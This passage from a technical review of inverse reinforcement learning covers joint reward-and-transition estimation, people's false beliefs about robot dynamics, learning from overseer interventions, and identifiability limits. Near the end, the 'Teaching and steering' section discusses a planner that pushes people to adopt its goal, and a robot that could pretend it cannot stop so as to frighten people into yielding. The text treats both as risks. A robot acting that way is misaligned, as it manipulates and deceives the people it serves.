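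The reward is a weighted sum of image brightness, which favours roads, and a feature that marks the goal. Both weights are 6, and γ is 0.99. The researchers calculated the soft policy and sampled demonstrations from it.

The learner knew which cells were forest but not how the forest affected movement. It used one transition model for each combination of direction and ground type, plus one for staying. These nine models have five possible outcomes each, for a total of 45 parameters. Because forest cells share the same models, a detour around one patch of forest provides information about all of them. If every cell had its own model, there would be 10,000 parameters, and the choices would constrain each one much less.

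The first of two baselines was the two-step method, with counted transitions and maximum causal entropy IRL. The second was relative entropy IRL, which estimates the effects of a reward function by reweighting sample trajectories from another policy. No such trajectories were available, so Herman and colleagues generated some using the counted transitions and a policy copied from the expert.

They used four measures:

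- the likelihood of new demonstrations from the true model
- the difference between the learned and true transition probabilities
- the difference between the learned and true policies
- the likelihood of demonstrations on a second satellite image, where the agent used the rewards and transitions it had learned on the first

They measured the two differences with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. The joint method did best on all four measures, and its advantage was clearest with few demonstrations. The difference in likelihood was statistically significant with more than three demonstrations on the first image and at least with more than 12 on the second.

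The second image is the harder test, because the agent may have to cross terrain that the expert avoided. But the conditions were close to ideal for the joint method, since the expert knew the real dynamics and chose actions exactly as the algorithm assumed. The better transition estimates show that choices can provide useful information in this case, but they don't show how quickly the advantage disappears as a real demonstrator departs from these conditions.

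### A good fit with the wrong transitions

A variant in Herman's thesis, which replaces the soft value equations with Bellman's equation, shows what can go wrong. The variant therefore assumes that the expert values each action as if all later choices will be perfect, but sometimes picks a worse action. Herman repeated the satellite-image experiment with demonstrations generated to match this assumption.

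At first, the variant assigned a higher likelihood to the expert's behaviour than the baselines did, but its transition model was less accurate and it did poorly on the second image. The errors were in the forest, where the expert seldom went. The recorded transitions therefore did little to constrain the forest model, and the algorithm had fitted it to chance features of the demonstrations.

Herman solved the problem by adding priors. One favoured transition models that spread the probability over several outcomes, and others kept the reward weights and the randomness of the policy from becoming extreme. With these priors, the variant outperformed the baselines on both images and its transition model became more accurate. He thinks the original method is less prone to this problem because its gradient depends on every action the expert might choose, while the variant's gradient depends only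 on the best one.

A corridor robot could make the same mistake. If it has no record of how people react to a fast approach, no data would stop it from changing its estimate of those reactions to explain why the operator drove slowly on a particular day. A close match to her driving would not reveal the error. The designers would need to test the model somewhere that requires a fast approach, or record how people react to a few fast approaches.

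### Steering a robot through a populated hallway

Herman's thesis also includes a test in which human demonstrators steered a simulated robot through a busy hallway and across an intersection into another corridor. The simulated pedestrians walked on the right and followed the social force model, which treats people as particles attracted to goals and repelled by obstacles. The shortest route ran diagonally across the hallway, but all the demonstrators kept to the right and moved with the crowd until they reached the intersection.

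The state was the robot's position on a coarse grid. It did not include the pedestrians' positions, so the transition probabilities included their effects. When the robot tried to move to the next cell, it might succeed, stay where it was, or end up to one side or behind. Herman used four transition models, one each for moving with the crowd, moving against it, crossing it and standing still. A separate program handled the detailed movements needed to avoid collisions. The reward features marked the goal, walking on the correct side and being close to a wall.

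The demonstrators provided 20 runs for training and validation, ten for testing and another ten that started from the other side of the hallway. A prior penalised transition models that differed from the one estimated from counts. The demonstrators' choices could change the model freely if the prior had zero weight, while an infinite weight would reduce the method to two steps, estimating the transitions and then learning the rewards.

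The joint method predicted the demonstrators' actions better than the two-step methods and relative entropy IRL, both in the original task and from the new starting positions. Its transition model was also closer to one that Herman estimated from a larger set of recordings. He reports that better transition estimates also help predict how long the robot will take to complete the task.

Increasing the prior's weight always made the transition model more accurate within the range Herman tried, but it helped to predict the demonstrators' actions only when there were few demonstrations. He attributes this to people not choosing exactly as the soft policy assumes. If so, a weak prior let the algorithm account for some of their quirks by altering the transition model. Herman chose the weight that best predicted held-out actions, acknowledging that this might make the transition model less accurate.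 A designer who wanted to use the transition model for a different task might reasonably choose a heavier prior.

The study does not show whether the method correctly separated what the demonstrators wanted from what they expected. They may have kept right because they thought it polite, which belongs in the reward function, or because pushing against the crowd would have been slow, which belongs in the transition model. The second task changed where the robot started but kept the goal and the direction of the crowd, so the method might have predicted the route well even if it had attributed keeping right to the wrong one. Reversing the crowd or emptying the hallway would have been a better test. The pedestrians were also simulated, so the transition probabilities describe the social force model rather than how people respond to robots.

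### A prior on the accuracy of the expert's model

In *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023) use a prior that represents how accurate they think the expert's beliefs are. They look for the reward function and believed transition model that maximise the average, over all recorded steps, of

log π(a | s) + λ log B(s′ | s, a)

When λ is zero, B can be any model that helps explain the expert's choices. When λ is large, B must also predict the recorded transitions well, and the choices mainly influence the parts of B that the recordings leave uncertain. The program finds the most probable pair of reward function and transition model, although the same framework could give a distribution over both.

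In the corridor, λ should not be zero, because a wrong p could then still reproduce the operator's choices if c changed to compensate. With any λ above zero, the recorded outcomes favour the pair of c and p whose p matches how often people yielded.

In longer tasks, optimistic beliefs can explain the same choices as higher rewards. The algorithm can make a demonstrated action more likely by increasing the reward in the states that the action leads to, or by changing B so that the action seems to lead to states that are already valuable. Wei and colleagues prove that without further assumptions, choices alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

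In an example on a five-by-five grid, an expert travels from the bottom left corner to the top right. Each method had to estimate which cell was the goal from 100 demonstrations of 50 steps. The method gave the correct cell a probability of 0.21 with λ = 0.001, 0.43 with λ = 0.5, and 0.41 with λ = 10, while a two-step method gave it 0.36. All four ranked the correct cell highest, but the two-step method and the one with λ = 0.001 also assigned high rewards to cells much further away.

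The learned transition models differed too. The real grid did not allow diagonal moves, but the two-step model and the model with λ = 0.001 predicted many of them. These errors were fairly random in the two-step model, but in the model with λ = 0.001 the diagonal moves tended to point towards the goal. We would expect this pattern if fitting the expert's choices makes B optimistic.

Wei and colleagues compare the version with λ = 0.001 to Herman and colleagues' method, which they describe as having no prior or a very weak one. The comparison fits the general form of that method, in which the expert's beliefs have their own parameters. But in the satellite-image experiment, the expert's beliefs and the real transitions shared parameters, so the recorded transitions counted as much as the choices, which corresponds to λ = 1.

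### Why a strong prior leads to caution

The title calls the approach robust because, with a large λ, it produces a pessimistic model of actions that are missing from the demonstrations. As before, the discounted likelihood of the demonstrated choices is their expected total reward minus E[V(s₀)], but now with an added error term. This term comes from differences between B and the real transitions at the demonstrated states and actions. A large λ keeps these differences small, so the term almost disappears. The algorithm can then increase the likelihood by making B predict worse results from actions missing from the demonstrations, which lowers V(s₀), the planner's expected value from the start.

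Suppose the operator never approaches anyone at double speed and the robot has no data on such approaches. If B, the model of what she believes, predicts that people yield readily to fast robots, her slow driving looks like a mistake. Lowering the predicted yielding rate makes her driving look sensible and also discourages the robot from trying the fast approach. Zeng and colleagues' two-level method achieves a similar effect with an explicit penalty for model uncertainty that engineers have to design. Fitting B to her driving produces this caution without a separate penalty, but it also makes B a biased estimate of her beliefs.

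Wei and colleagues also bound the difference between the expert's and the learner's expected reward in the real environment. It is at most

ε_π / (1 − γ) + γ (C + 1) R √(2ε_B) / (1 − γ)²

where ε_π measures how poorly the learned policy predicts the expert's actions, and ε_B is the average KL divergence between the real transitions and B in the situations the expert visits. R is the largest absolute reward plus the logarithm of the number of actions. C is the largest ratio between how often the learner and the expert take any particular action in any particular state. With γ = 0.99, the bound multiplies ε_π by 100 and √(2ε_B) by 9,900(C + 1)R. These worst-case numbers are too large to predict what a robot will do, but they explain why the researchers insist on accurate transitions. If the learner goes somewhere the expert never goes, C is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

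### Continuous control

For problems with too many states to list, Wei and colleagues estimate the gradient by simulation. Their program first improves a policy inside an ensemble of neural-network transition models. Then it simulates paths from recorded states, some starting with the expert's action and others with an action chosen by the current policy. It takes one step to raise the reward along the expert's paths relative to the policy's, then several to adjust the transition models, which must still predict the recorded transitions.

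This is the full method, BM-IRL. A simpler version, RM-IRL, assumes that λ is large. It compares the policy's simulated paths directly with the recorded ones and adjusts the transition models only to lower the policy's expected value, while keeping them accurate on the recordings.

The researchers tested both on the same nine combinations of simulated bodies and transition recordings that Zeng and colleagues used. The algorithms learned rewards from ten expert demonstrations, but transitions from the separate recordings, which contained behaviour of varying quality. When updating the transition models, the algorithms gave the recorded transitions 100 times the weight of the choices. The experiments therefore do not show how well the method works when demonstrations are the only data.

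One of the two versions earned the most reward in six of the nine combinations and came very close to the best method in two more. In the ninth, the half-cheetah with recordings from a policy that was still learning, Zeng and colleagues' method did significantly better. Wei and colleagues suggest that these recordings included too little expert behaviour, which made the learned model too pessimistic. They took the competing methods' scores from Zeng and colleagues' paper rather than rerunning those methods, so small differences may not mean much.

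BM-IRL outperformed the simpler version in seven of the nine combinations but was less stable, and its performance could alternate between nearly optimal and mediocre during training. Wei and colleagues attribute this to noisy estimates from the simulated paths and to changing the reward function and the transition models at the same time. They also found that giving too little weight to the pessimistic adjustment led to severe model exploitation, in which the policy takes advantage of errors in the model. An engineer who uses this approach to avoid designing an uncertainty penalty therefore still has to tune that weight carefully.

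### When joint estimation beats two steps

In a single corridor with no prior on c, joint estimation gives the same answer as two-step estimation, because the operator's choices cannot improve the estimate of p. Her choices become useful when the same reward function has to explain what she does in several places.

Suppose a long log shows that p is 0.8 in the first corridor, so her choices there give c = 20 with a standard error of 1.5. In a second corridor, she passes only 12 times in 100, and eight of those 12 people yield. The outcomes alone give p = 0.67 with a standard error of 0.14. But if she dislikes blockages equally in both corridors, the robot can reuse c, and her 100 choices then also give p = 0.67, with a standard error of about 0.02. The robot would need to watch more than 500 passes to estimate p that precisely from outcomes alone.

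This precision depends on the model of how she chooses. If β is 0.5 instead of 1, the same choices imply that c is 10 and that p in the second corridor is only 0.4. The robot would still estimate p as 0.67, with a small standard error. At that true p of 0.4, about five of the 12 people should have yielded on average, but eight could have done so by chance, so the recorded outcomes might not reveal the error. A two-step robot's estimate of p would be less precise, but an error in β would not affect it.

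Joint estimation is most attractive when the demonstrator knows the environment well, the recordings contain little information about some important transitions, and the same parameters apply in many situations. The satellite-image task met all these conditions. Estimating transitions and rewards in two steps is safer when the robot can measure the transitions directly, or when the designers have little confidence in their model of how the demonstrator chooses actions.

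A designer can also combine the two approaches. Herman and colleagues point out that the algorithm can hold known parameters fixed and estimate only the others. A corridor robot could take p from its log for corridors where it has seen hundreds of meetings, and infer p from the operator's choices only where it has seen few. Wei and colleagues' λ has a similar effect, because recorded transitions constrain the model most where there are many of them. If the robot later collects enough recordings in the second corridor, it can compare them with the p it inferred from her choices. A large difference would suggest that the model of how she chooses is wrong or that she is mistaken about how people there behave.

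## When the person has a wrong picture of how the robot behaves

Suppose the corridor operator assigns a penalty c of 20 to a blockage. People yield with probability p = 0.8, but she is new to the building and thinks p is 0.7. She values passing at 1 and waiting at 2, so with β = 1 she passes only 27% of the time. If the robot knows the real p and assumes she does too, it infers that c is 35. It will then wait wherever p is below 0.82, including in her own corridor, where it should pass according to her actual penalty of 20. More demonstrations would make the robot more certain of the wrong value. The Boltzmann choice model does not allow for such systematic mistakes. Her choices were sensible under her internal dynamics, the transition model she believes.

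Ratings can mislead a robot in the same way. *What Is It You Really Want of Me?* (Gong and Zhang, 2020) describes a cleaning robot that can handle most floors but slips on hardwood and can get stuck. If it gets stuck in a hardwood living room and slowly cleans it anyway, a user who thinks it can clean only one room at a time may rate it highly. The robot would then learn that the user wants it to stay in one room. Another user, who doesn't know about the hardwood problem, might give it a low rating for sensibly skipping the living room.

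### Learning beliefs from tasks with known rewards

A robot can infer what people believe by watching them do tasks whose rewards it already knows. If the designers tell the operator to treat a blockage as a penalty of 20, her 27 passes in 100 imply that she thinks p is 0.7. The robot can later use 0.7 to interpret her choices when c is unknown, and the true value, 0.8, to plan its own actions. This works only if she adopts the reward she was given. If she also worries about startling people, the robot will mistake that worry for a belief about yielding.

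Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, apply this idea to longer tasks. Each training task i has a known reward function rᵢ and its own action-values Qᵢ, but the person's believed transition model B is the same in all of them. If the person plans with B, the soft value equations should hold, so this error should be zero for every state and action:

δᵢ(s, a) = Qᵢ(s, a) − Σₛ′ B(s′ | s, a) [ rᵢ(s, a, s′) + γ Vᵢ(s′) ]

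The program adjusts B and all the Qᵢ together to minimise

−Σ log πᵢ(a | s) + (ρ/2) Σ δᵢ(s, a)²

where πᵢ is the Boltzmann policy for Qᵢ and ρ sets the weight of the second term. The first term makes the action-values explain what the person did, and the second keeps them consistent with B. The recorded next states play no part in fitting B, because they show what really happened and not what the person expected. When there are too many states to list, the program checks the error only at a sample of states, and B predicts a single next state instead of a distribution.

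With only one training task, B can become too optimistic, as in Wei and colleagues' grid example, and predict that every action leads straight to the target. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks with different targets. They also try a prior that assumes the person expects only outcomes that some real action could produce, as if the person had mixed up the buttons.

Once the robot has B, it can help without knowing the person's goal. It works out which next state the person expects from their input a_H, and then chooses the action that comes closest to producing it under the real transition model T:

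a = the action that minimises KL( B(s′ | s, a_H) ‖ T(s′ | s, a) )

Suppose the operator pushes the joystick halfway, expecting 0.5 metres per second, when half a push gives 1. The robot treats the input as a quarter push. But if the estimate of B is wrong and she knew what half a push would do, the robot will move at half the speed she wanted.

### Scrambled buttons and a lunar lander

In the first simulation, a user moved around a seven-by-seven grid with the direction buttons scrambled. The method learned the user's beliefs more accurately with more training tasks, and when the scrambling was the same everywhere. The button prior helped in some of those cases but had mixed effects when the scrambling varied from place to place. In the second simulation, the user steered a point towards a target as if the point had no inertia, and so kept overshooting. The method recovered the user's belief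 that the controls set velocity, when they really set acceleration. Both simulations used 1,000 demonstrations per training task, far more than most people would give.

A third simulation tested whether the estimated beliefs help in learning rewards. Maximum causal entropy IRL failed when it assumed that the scrambled user knew the real transitions, but it learned accurate rewards when it used the estimated ones. A variant of Herman and colleagues' joint method, which had to infer both beliefs and rewards from the same demonstrations, did better than chance but much worse than IRL with the estimated transitions. The gap shows how much the tasks with known rewards contribute, in line with Armstrong and Mindermann's 2018 proof that people's preferences cannot be separated from their biases using behaviour alone.

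Reddy and colleagues then asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each person played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without, in varying order. Because some people began with assistance, the program learned its model of players' beliefs from earlier participants' unassisted play. Models fitted afterwards to each person's own play were the same, which suggests that the players had much the same misconception.

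The learned model had a slower game speed than the real game, meaning the players acted as if forces were weaker and everything happened more slowly. With assistance, they landed successfully more often and crashed less often (p < 0.0001 for both). They also switched between thrusters more, making 84 actions a minute instead of 18. They rated how far they agreed that the game carried out their intended actions on a seven-point scale, and the rating rose from 2.75 to 5.25. Agreement with "I didn't crash" rose only from 1.17 to 3, so they still crashed a good deal.

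It is less clear that the players had false beliefs. Someone who understood the game perfectly but reacted slowly might also play as if it ran at a lower speed, and would also benefit when assistance slowed the lander by 30%. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge a similar possibility, that people know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort. The distinction may not matter for assistance, but it would if the designers wanted to correct the belief by explaining the physics. The study also compared the method only with no assistance, and the models of continuous dynamics had at most seven parameters.

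### Ratings under false beliefs

Gong and Zhang do without tasks that have known rewards. Their method, GeReL, infers the reward function and the person's beliefs from ratings of the robot's behaviour, given the robot's real transition model. It assumes that the person imagines how the robot ought to act, and rates it by how well it matches. For a demonstration with n actions, the expected rating is

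rating = (highest rating) × [ π(a₁ | s₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × … × π(aₙ | sₙ) ]^(1/n)

where π is the policy that the person's rewards and beliefs imply. Suppose the cleaning robot makes two choices on a ten-point scale. The user gives the first a probability of 0.9. The second is to skip the living room, which has a probability of 0.1 for a user who thinks the robot can clean any floor and 0.9 for one who knows about the hardwood. The first user's expected rating is 3 and the second's is 9, although both want the same thing.

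The formula gives an odd result when there are several good ways to do a task. If two actions are equally good at every step, each has a probability of about 0.5, so even a perfect demonstration has an expected rating of about 5.

To fit the model, GeReL keeps a Gaussian distribution over the reward weights and a Dirichlet distribution over each set of believed transition probabilities. It draws samples from both, calculates the ratings they predict, and shifts the distributions towards samples whose predictions match the actual ratings, while keeping the distributions close to the prior.

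In a simulated seven-by-seven grid, the rater believed either that the up and down actions were reversed or that all four directions were rotated. The table shows the distance between the learned and true values, so lower is better.

| Method | Reward error, reversed | Reward error, rotated | Belief error, reversed | Belief error, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeReL | 12.17 | 12.61 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
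| Joint method adapted to ratings | 16.43 | 17.62 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| GeReL, assuming correct beliefs | 26.72 | 23.96 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Maximum entropy IRL, assuming correct beliefs | 23.32 | 28.02 | 0.56 | 0.91 |

With the reversed actions, the two methods that assumed correct beliefs learned roughly the opposite of the true preferences. GeReL, the joint method, found the right pattern of rewards but was less accurate about their sizes. The test favoured GeReL because the simulated rater had the kind of false belief that GeReL was built to find.

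The user study involved a robot that fetches coffee and can hold an umbrella in the rain, at the risk of spilling the coffee. Participants saw seven demonstrations by either a humanoid or a wheeled robot. The researchers had decided that the humanoid was less likely to spill. They excluded 16 of the 40 participants for careless answers, which left 12 for each robot. On a five-point scale, participants thought the humanoid was more likely to spill than the wheeled robot (3.58 against 2.92, p = 0.047) and cared more about the humanoid getting wet (3.67 against 2.83, p = 0.027).

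GeReL correctly inferred both differences from the ratings. The version that assumed correct beliefs got one of them backwards, concluding that people cared more about the wheeled robot getting wet. The evidence is thin, because the groups were small, the p-values were not far below 0.05, and the check covered only which robot scored higher on each question. Participants also had no way of knowing which robot spilled more, because the researchers had made that up.

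*What Do You Want Me To Do?* (Gong, 2022) extends the approach to comparisons and continuous control. In Gong's example, the user of a delivery robot prefers it to take a distant footbridge because she wrongly thinks it would hit people on the pedestrian crossing. A robot that learned from her preference without accounting for this mistake would always use the bridge and waste energy. Gong's method, PrefBias, assumes that the user's beliefs are a distorted version of the real dynamics, and queries the user about the behaviours on which the two differ most. The robot then plans with the learned rewards and the real dynamics. In simulations where the people were also simulated, PrefBias outperformed PEBBLE, the preference-learning method that Liu and colleagues also used for comparison, and came close to an algorithm that was given the true rewards.

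A robot that detects a person's false belief about how it behaves could also tell them about it, or behave more as they expect. Gong tried the second option in a simulated driving task. A car that balanced its own reward against people's expectations received an average rating of 7.6, while one that pursued only its reward received 5.0. However, a robot that accommodates mistaken expectations sometimes does worse at the task.

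### Beliefs about what the robot will do next

People who compare short clips may also be judging what they think the robot would do after the clip ends. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), keep the form of the Bradley-Terry model but replace the total reward of each clip with

Σₜ γᵗ [ Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_t) ]

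where Q and V assume that the robot will go on to act as the person imagines. Their example is a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. Someone who thinks the car drives perfectly will prefer the cliff road. If training then produces a car that imitates the clip imperfectly, it may go over the edge.

In the corridor, suppose one clip stops just as the robot starts to pass and another shows it waiting. The viewer knows that p is 0.6 but thinks that the robot will back out if the person doesn't yield, for a reward of −1. She values passing at 5.6 and waiting at 2, so she prefers the first clip with probability 0.97. In fact the robot cannot back out and a blockage has a reward of −20, so the value of passing is −2. If she knew that, she would prefer the first clip with probability 0.02.

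Dandekar and colleagues argue that people should judge clips by what the robot will be able to do after training, not by what a perfect robot would do. In their simulations, assuming a perfect robot often led to a worse policy. They also found that changing people's beliefs about a robot's abilities significantly changed their preferences. Designers can therefore show people what the robot can and cannot do before asking them to choose, although nobody knows exactly how capable the robot will be until training ends.

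### When the person learns

The methods so far treat a person's beliefs as fixed, but people learn from what the robot does. For example, a regular visitor might think that the corridor robot always stops at the last moment, and so yield only half the time. Passing is then worth −5 and waiting 2, so a planner that treats her belief as fixed will wait at every meeting. If one attempt to pass would change her mind and raise p to 0.9, every later pass would be worth 7. The first attempt earns 7 less than waiting, but each later meeting earns 5 more, so the robot recovers the loss by the second later meeting.

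In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) use a planning state that contains both the physical state x and the person's current internal model θ_H, which may describe the robot's physics, a goal or preferences. A learned function f_L predicts how θ_H changes as the person acts and sees the results. The transition model weights each possible human action by its probability under θ_H and predicts both where the robot will go and what the person will believe afterwards.

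Fitting f_L is hard because nobody can observe θ_H, and the person's policy changes whenever θ_H does. Tian and colleagues simplify the problem by assuming that the physics is linear and the person's reward is quadratic. A standard equation from control theory then gives the person's policy for any θ_H, and a neural network can learn f_L from recordings of people getting used to the robot.

For teaching, the robot's reward is

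−‖θ_H − θ*‖² − ‖u − u_H‖²

where θ* describes the real physics, u_H is the person's command and u is the command the robot carries out, an equal mix of the person's and its own. The first term penalises false beliefs and the second penalises interfering. In simulations with a lander and a robot arm, the planner corrected people's beliefs faster than unassisted practice did, and almost as fast as a planner that knew exactly how they learned. It usually stopped interfering once they had learned. The exception was a simulated person who ignored small errors, so the robot kept pushing without teaching them anything more.

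Twelve people provided recordings for the real test, and another ten took part in it. The ten participants guided a robot arm around a diamond by pointing in front of a webcam, while software made the arm drift in one direction. Each person faced one drift with teaching and a different one without, in varying order, and had three attempts of about a minute at each. With teaching, their commands were significantly closer to the best ones (F(1, 19) = 12.943, p = 0.001). The robot had found that it could teach people by exaggerating the drift at first so that they noticed it, as a human instructor might.

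Participants did not report controlling the arm better (p = 0.689) or understanding it better (p = 0.299). Tian and colleagues suggest that a minute was too short to notice a difference. The robot could intervene throughout the teaching condition, so the study does not show whether people would keep the skill without its interventions.

### Teaching and steering

The same planner can change what people want. In another simulation, a person was moving an object to one of three trays without noticing that only one had room. The robot was rewarded for getting the object to the tray with room and for interfering little, but not for persuasion. It still pushed hard early on, until the person adopted its goal, because that saved effort later. A robot that assumed people never change their minds pushed too weakly and eventually gave in.

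Tian and colleagues state that they assume the robot "knows best", which is an uncomfortable assumption when the robot can alter people's goals. They partly answer this concern by suggesting that only the person's subgoal may have changed, not the underlying wish to put the object where it fits. But they concede that robots will often fail to represent this distinction. They also point out that robots influence what people believe whether or not they plan to, so ignoring the influence does not remove it. They warn that if a person is short-sighted in a way the model omits, the network will compensate with wrong beliefs, and the robot may influence the person in unintended ways.

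The reply is convincing for a full tray, but the planner would put the same pressure on the person if its sensors were wrong and the person had chosen well. Similarly, in the corridor, the robot gains as much from frightening the visitor into yielding when it is only pretending that it cannot stop as when it really cannot. The teaching reward discourages this pretence because it penalises false beliefs, whereas a reward for getting through quickly would encourage it. Designers who let a robot plan over people's beliefs should therefore include such a penalty, and they should be much more reluctant to let it plan over people's goals.

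A robot can also show the user what it believes. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes a robot that moves in a way that reveals which goal it infers the user has, instead of silently helping towards the most likely one. The user can then correct the robot if they see that it has inferred the wrong goal.

### When people take over from the robot

An overseer who can take control at any moment has to guess what the robot is about to do. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE* (model-based intervention learning), treat this guess as part of the data. Let a be the action the overseer would take, M(a′ | s) the probability she gives to each action the robot might take next, and k the effort of taking over. She intervenes with probability

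Φ( Q(s, a) − Σₐ′ M(a′ | s) Q(s, a′) − k )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The full model averages this over her possible actions, using the Boltzmann choice model. She is more likely to step in when a mistake would be serious, as when a robot arm moves quickly towards a glass jar rather than a plastic one.

Suppose the corridor overseer values passing at −2, waiting at 2, and the effort of taking over at −1, and would wait if she took over. If she thinks the robot is equally likely to pass or wait, she takes over with probability 0.84. If she thinks it will wait nine times in ten, the probability falls to 0.27. Her inaction is therefore evidence that she approves of what she expects the robot to do, which may not be what it does.

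MILE trains one neural network for the robot's policy and another for M, using both the person's interventions and the moments when the person did nothing. It needs no reward function, because under the Boltzmann model the difference between two actions' values equals the difference between their log probabilities. In four simulated tasks, it matched or beat every other method compared. The tests favored MILE because the simulated overseers intervened according to its own model.

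The real task was to fit an eight-sided block through a matching hole. A policy trained on 120 demonstrations could not do it, but with MILE the robot succeeded 80% of the time after four rounds of three supervised attempts each. The other methods improved little. In a separate study, ten people took over about 30–40% of the time, and MILE predicted these interventions better than a classifier trained on earlier rounds.

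Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that they assume overseers have an accurate picture of the robot's policy. To help make this true, they first showed each participant three of the robot's attempts. That assumption becomes harder to maintain as the robot learns, because every round of training changes the policy the overseer has just got used to. They also don't account for how people wait to see whether a robot will recover before stepping in. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) drops the assumption that the person's picture is accurate, in a setting where a person and a robot steer together. The operator's model of the robot may be incomplete or wrong, and the robot has to adapt its help using only the measurements and its own inputs so far.

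## What the data can and cannot tell apart

Watching a person for longer does not always reveal what they want. Suppose engineers have watched the corridor operator so often that they know her passing rate exactly, and it is 88%. If β is 1, she values passing at 2 more than waiting, so at 4 in total. Her value for passing is 10p − c(1 − p), where p is the yielding rate she expects. Every pair of p and c that makes this expression equal 4 therefore explains her choices perfectly, including these three:

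| Yielding rate she expects (p) | Cost of a blockage (c) | Her passing rate | Value of passing if p is really 0.7 | What the robot should then do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 10 | 88% | 4 | Pass |
| 0.8 | 20 | 88% | 1 | Wait |
| 0.9 | 50 | 88% | −8 | Wait |

Suppose the engineers measure p and get 0.7. The robot should then pass if c is 10 and wait if c is 20 or 50. The engineers can infer from the operator's choice that c is 10 only if she also expected p to be 0.7. If she expected 0.9, c is 50, and a robot that assumed c was 10 would score 10 less per meeting than one that waited.

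A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine its value. The operator's choices supply one number for two unknowns, p and c, so neither is identifiable from those choices. Rawat and Rust count similarly for MDPs in general. With ten states and three actions, a policy has 20 free probabilities, while the reward function has 30 values and the transition model has 270 free probabilities.

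### Rewards when the transitions are known

If the operator and the robot both know the transition model, the ambiguity in the table disappears. In tasks with several steps, a different one remains. Choices reveal how much better one action is than another, but not how good it is to be in the state at all. Take any function h that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward function to

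r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s)

If V solves the soft value equations for r, then V − h solves them for r_h. When we put V − h into the equation for Q, the terms containing h(s′) cancel and leave Q(s, a) − h(s). The change subtracts the same h(s) from V and from Q for every action, so the policy exp(Q − V) stays the same. Researchers call the change from r to r_h potential-based shaping.

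Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that shaping accounts for all the ambiguity if the person follows the maximum causal entropy model and rewards depend only on the state and action. Economists had studied the same problem, and Magnac and Thesmar published the classical result in 2002. That result also applies to robots because the economists' model and the maximum entropy model lead to the same equations and choice probabilities, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) shows.

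To see why shaping matters, suppose the robot starts in a lobby, enters the corridor and then crosses it in one step. Let γ be 0.9, and let h be 10 in the corridor and 0 elsewhere. Shaping adds 9 to the reward for entering and subtracts 10 from the reward for crossing. Discounted back to the lobby, the later loss is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the two cancel. Now suppose the lobby door jams half the time. The robot still gets the extra 9 for each attempt to enter, but it loses the 10 only if it gets in. Each attempt therefore looks 4.5 better than it is, and the robot may keep pushing at a jammed door.

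Rawat and Rust give an extreme case, where the reward for each action is the logarithm of how often the person takes it. This is shaping with h = V, and it fits the behaviour perfectly. In the corridor, the reward is −0.13 for passing and −2.13 for waiting, so a robot using it would pass even where nobody yields.

The ambiguity is often harmless. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that every reward function in the shaping family gives the same difference in value between any two policies, as long as the transitions and the discount factor do not change. This is because shaping lowers the value of a state by h(s) whichever policy the robot follows. Even the logarithm of the operator's choice rates therefore works as a reward function for comparing policies in her own corridor. But the choice of reward function within the family matters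 when the robot moves to a building where people yield at a different rate, or when its designers want to know what the operator cares about.

### Preferences or a way of deciding

So far, the robot has been given the rule that turns the operator's preferences into choices. In 2018, Armstrong and Mindermann asked what happens if it has to learn that rule as well. The operator may be a Boltzmann chooser for whom c is 20. She may instead have the opposite rewards, so that she likes blockages, and favour the options she likes least. Or she may have no preferences and simply have a habit of passing 88% of the time. No record of her behaviour, however long, could rule out the last two explanations, because reversing both her rewards and her way of choosing leaves the predicted choices unchanged, and a habit can be as detailed as the record.

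Choosing the simplest explanation does not rule out such degenerate solutions, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved in a result that Skalse and Abate (2024) recount in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces both the reward function and the decision procedure. Any explanation has to reproduce the behaviour, and the habit does little more than that. A realistic account of someone who gets tired, misjudges speeds and has mixed feelings about robots probably needs a longer program, so a learner that prefers short programs may well choose the habit.

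Simplicity assumptions are more useful once the designers have chosen a decision procedure, because they can narrow down the reward function. Rawat and Rust describe a 2018 example in which Fu and colleagues assumed that the reward depends on the state and not on the action. If the transitions are also deterministic, this assumption is enough to recover the reward function up to a constant. Fu and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged "ant" and then disabled two of its legs. With the learned reward function, the ant developed a new way to crawl, while an ant trained only to match the original behaviour failed completely.

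The assumption would be wrong for a person who minds the effort of stepping aside, since that effort depends on the action. The learner could still fit the person's behaviour well, so the designers need a reason other than a good fit to believe that the reward is simple in the way they assume.

### Which wrong assumptions are harmless

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines how far the inferred reward function can be from the true one when the robot has unlimited data but a slightly wrong model of the person. Their measure of this distance ignores shaping and other changes that never affect which policy is better. It is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in the opposite order.

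A wrong β is harmless by this measure. In the corridor example, the operator's 88% gives c = 20 if β is 1 and c = 25 if β is 2, but passing is better than waiting for both values of c when p = 0.8. The theorem covers only the ranking under the transition model used for learning, so the error can still matter in a corridor with a different p. If p is 0.75, the robot should pass if c is 20 and wait if c is 25.

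Some errors in the form of the choice model are also harmless. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier result by Skalse and Abate about robots that wrongly assume people follow the Boltzmann model. Given enough data, such a robot will still learn the right best actions if people choose the best action more often than any other.

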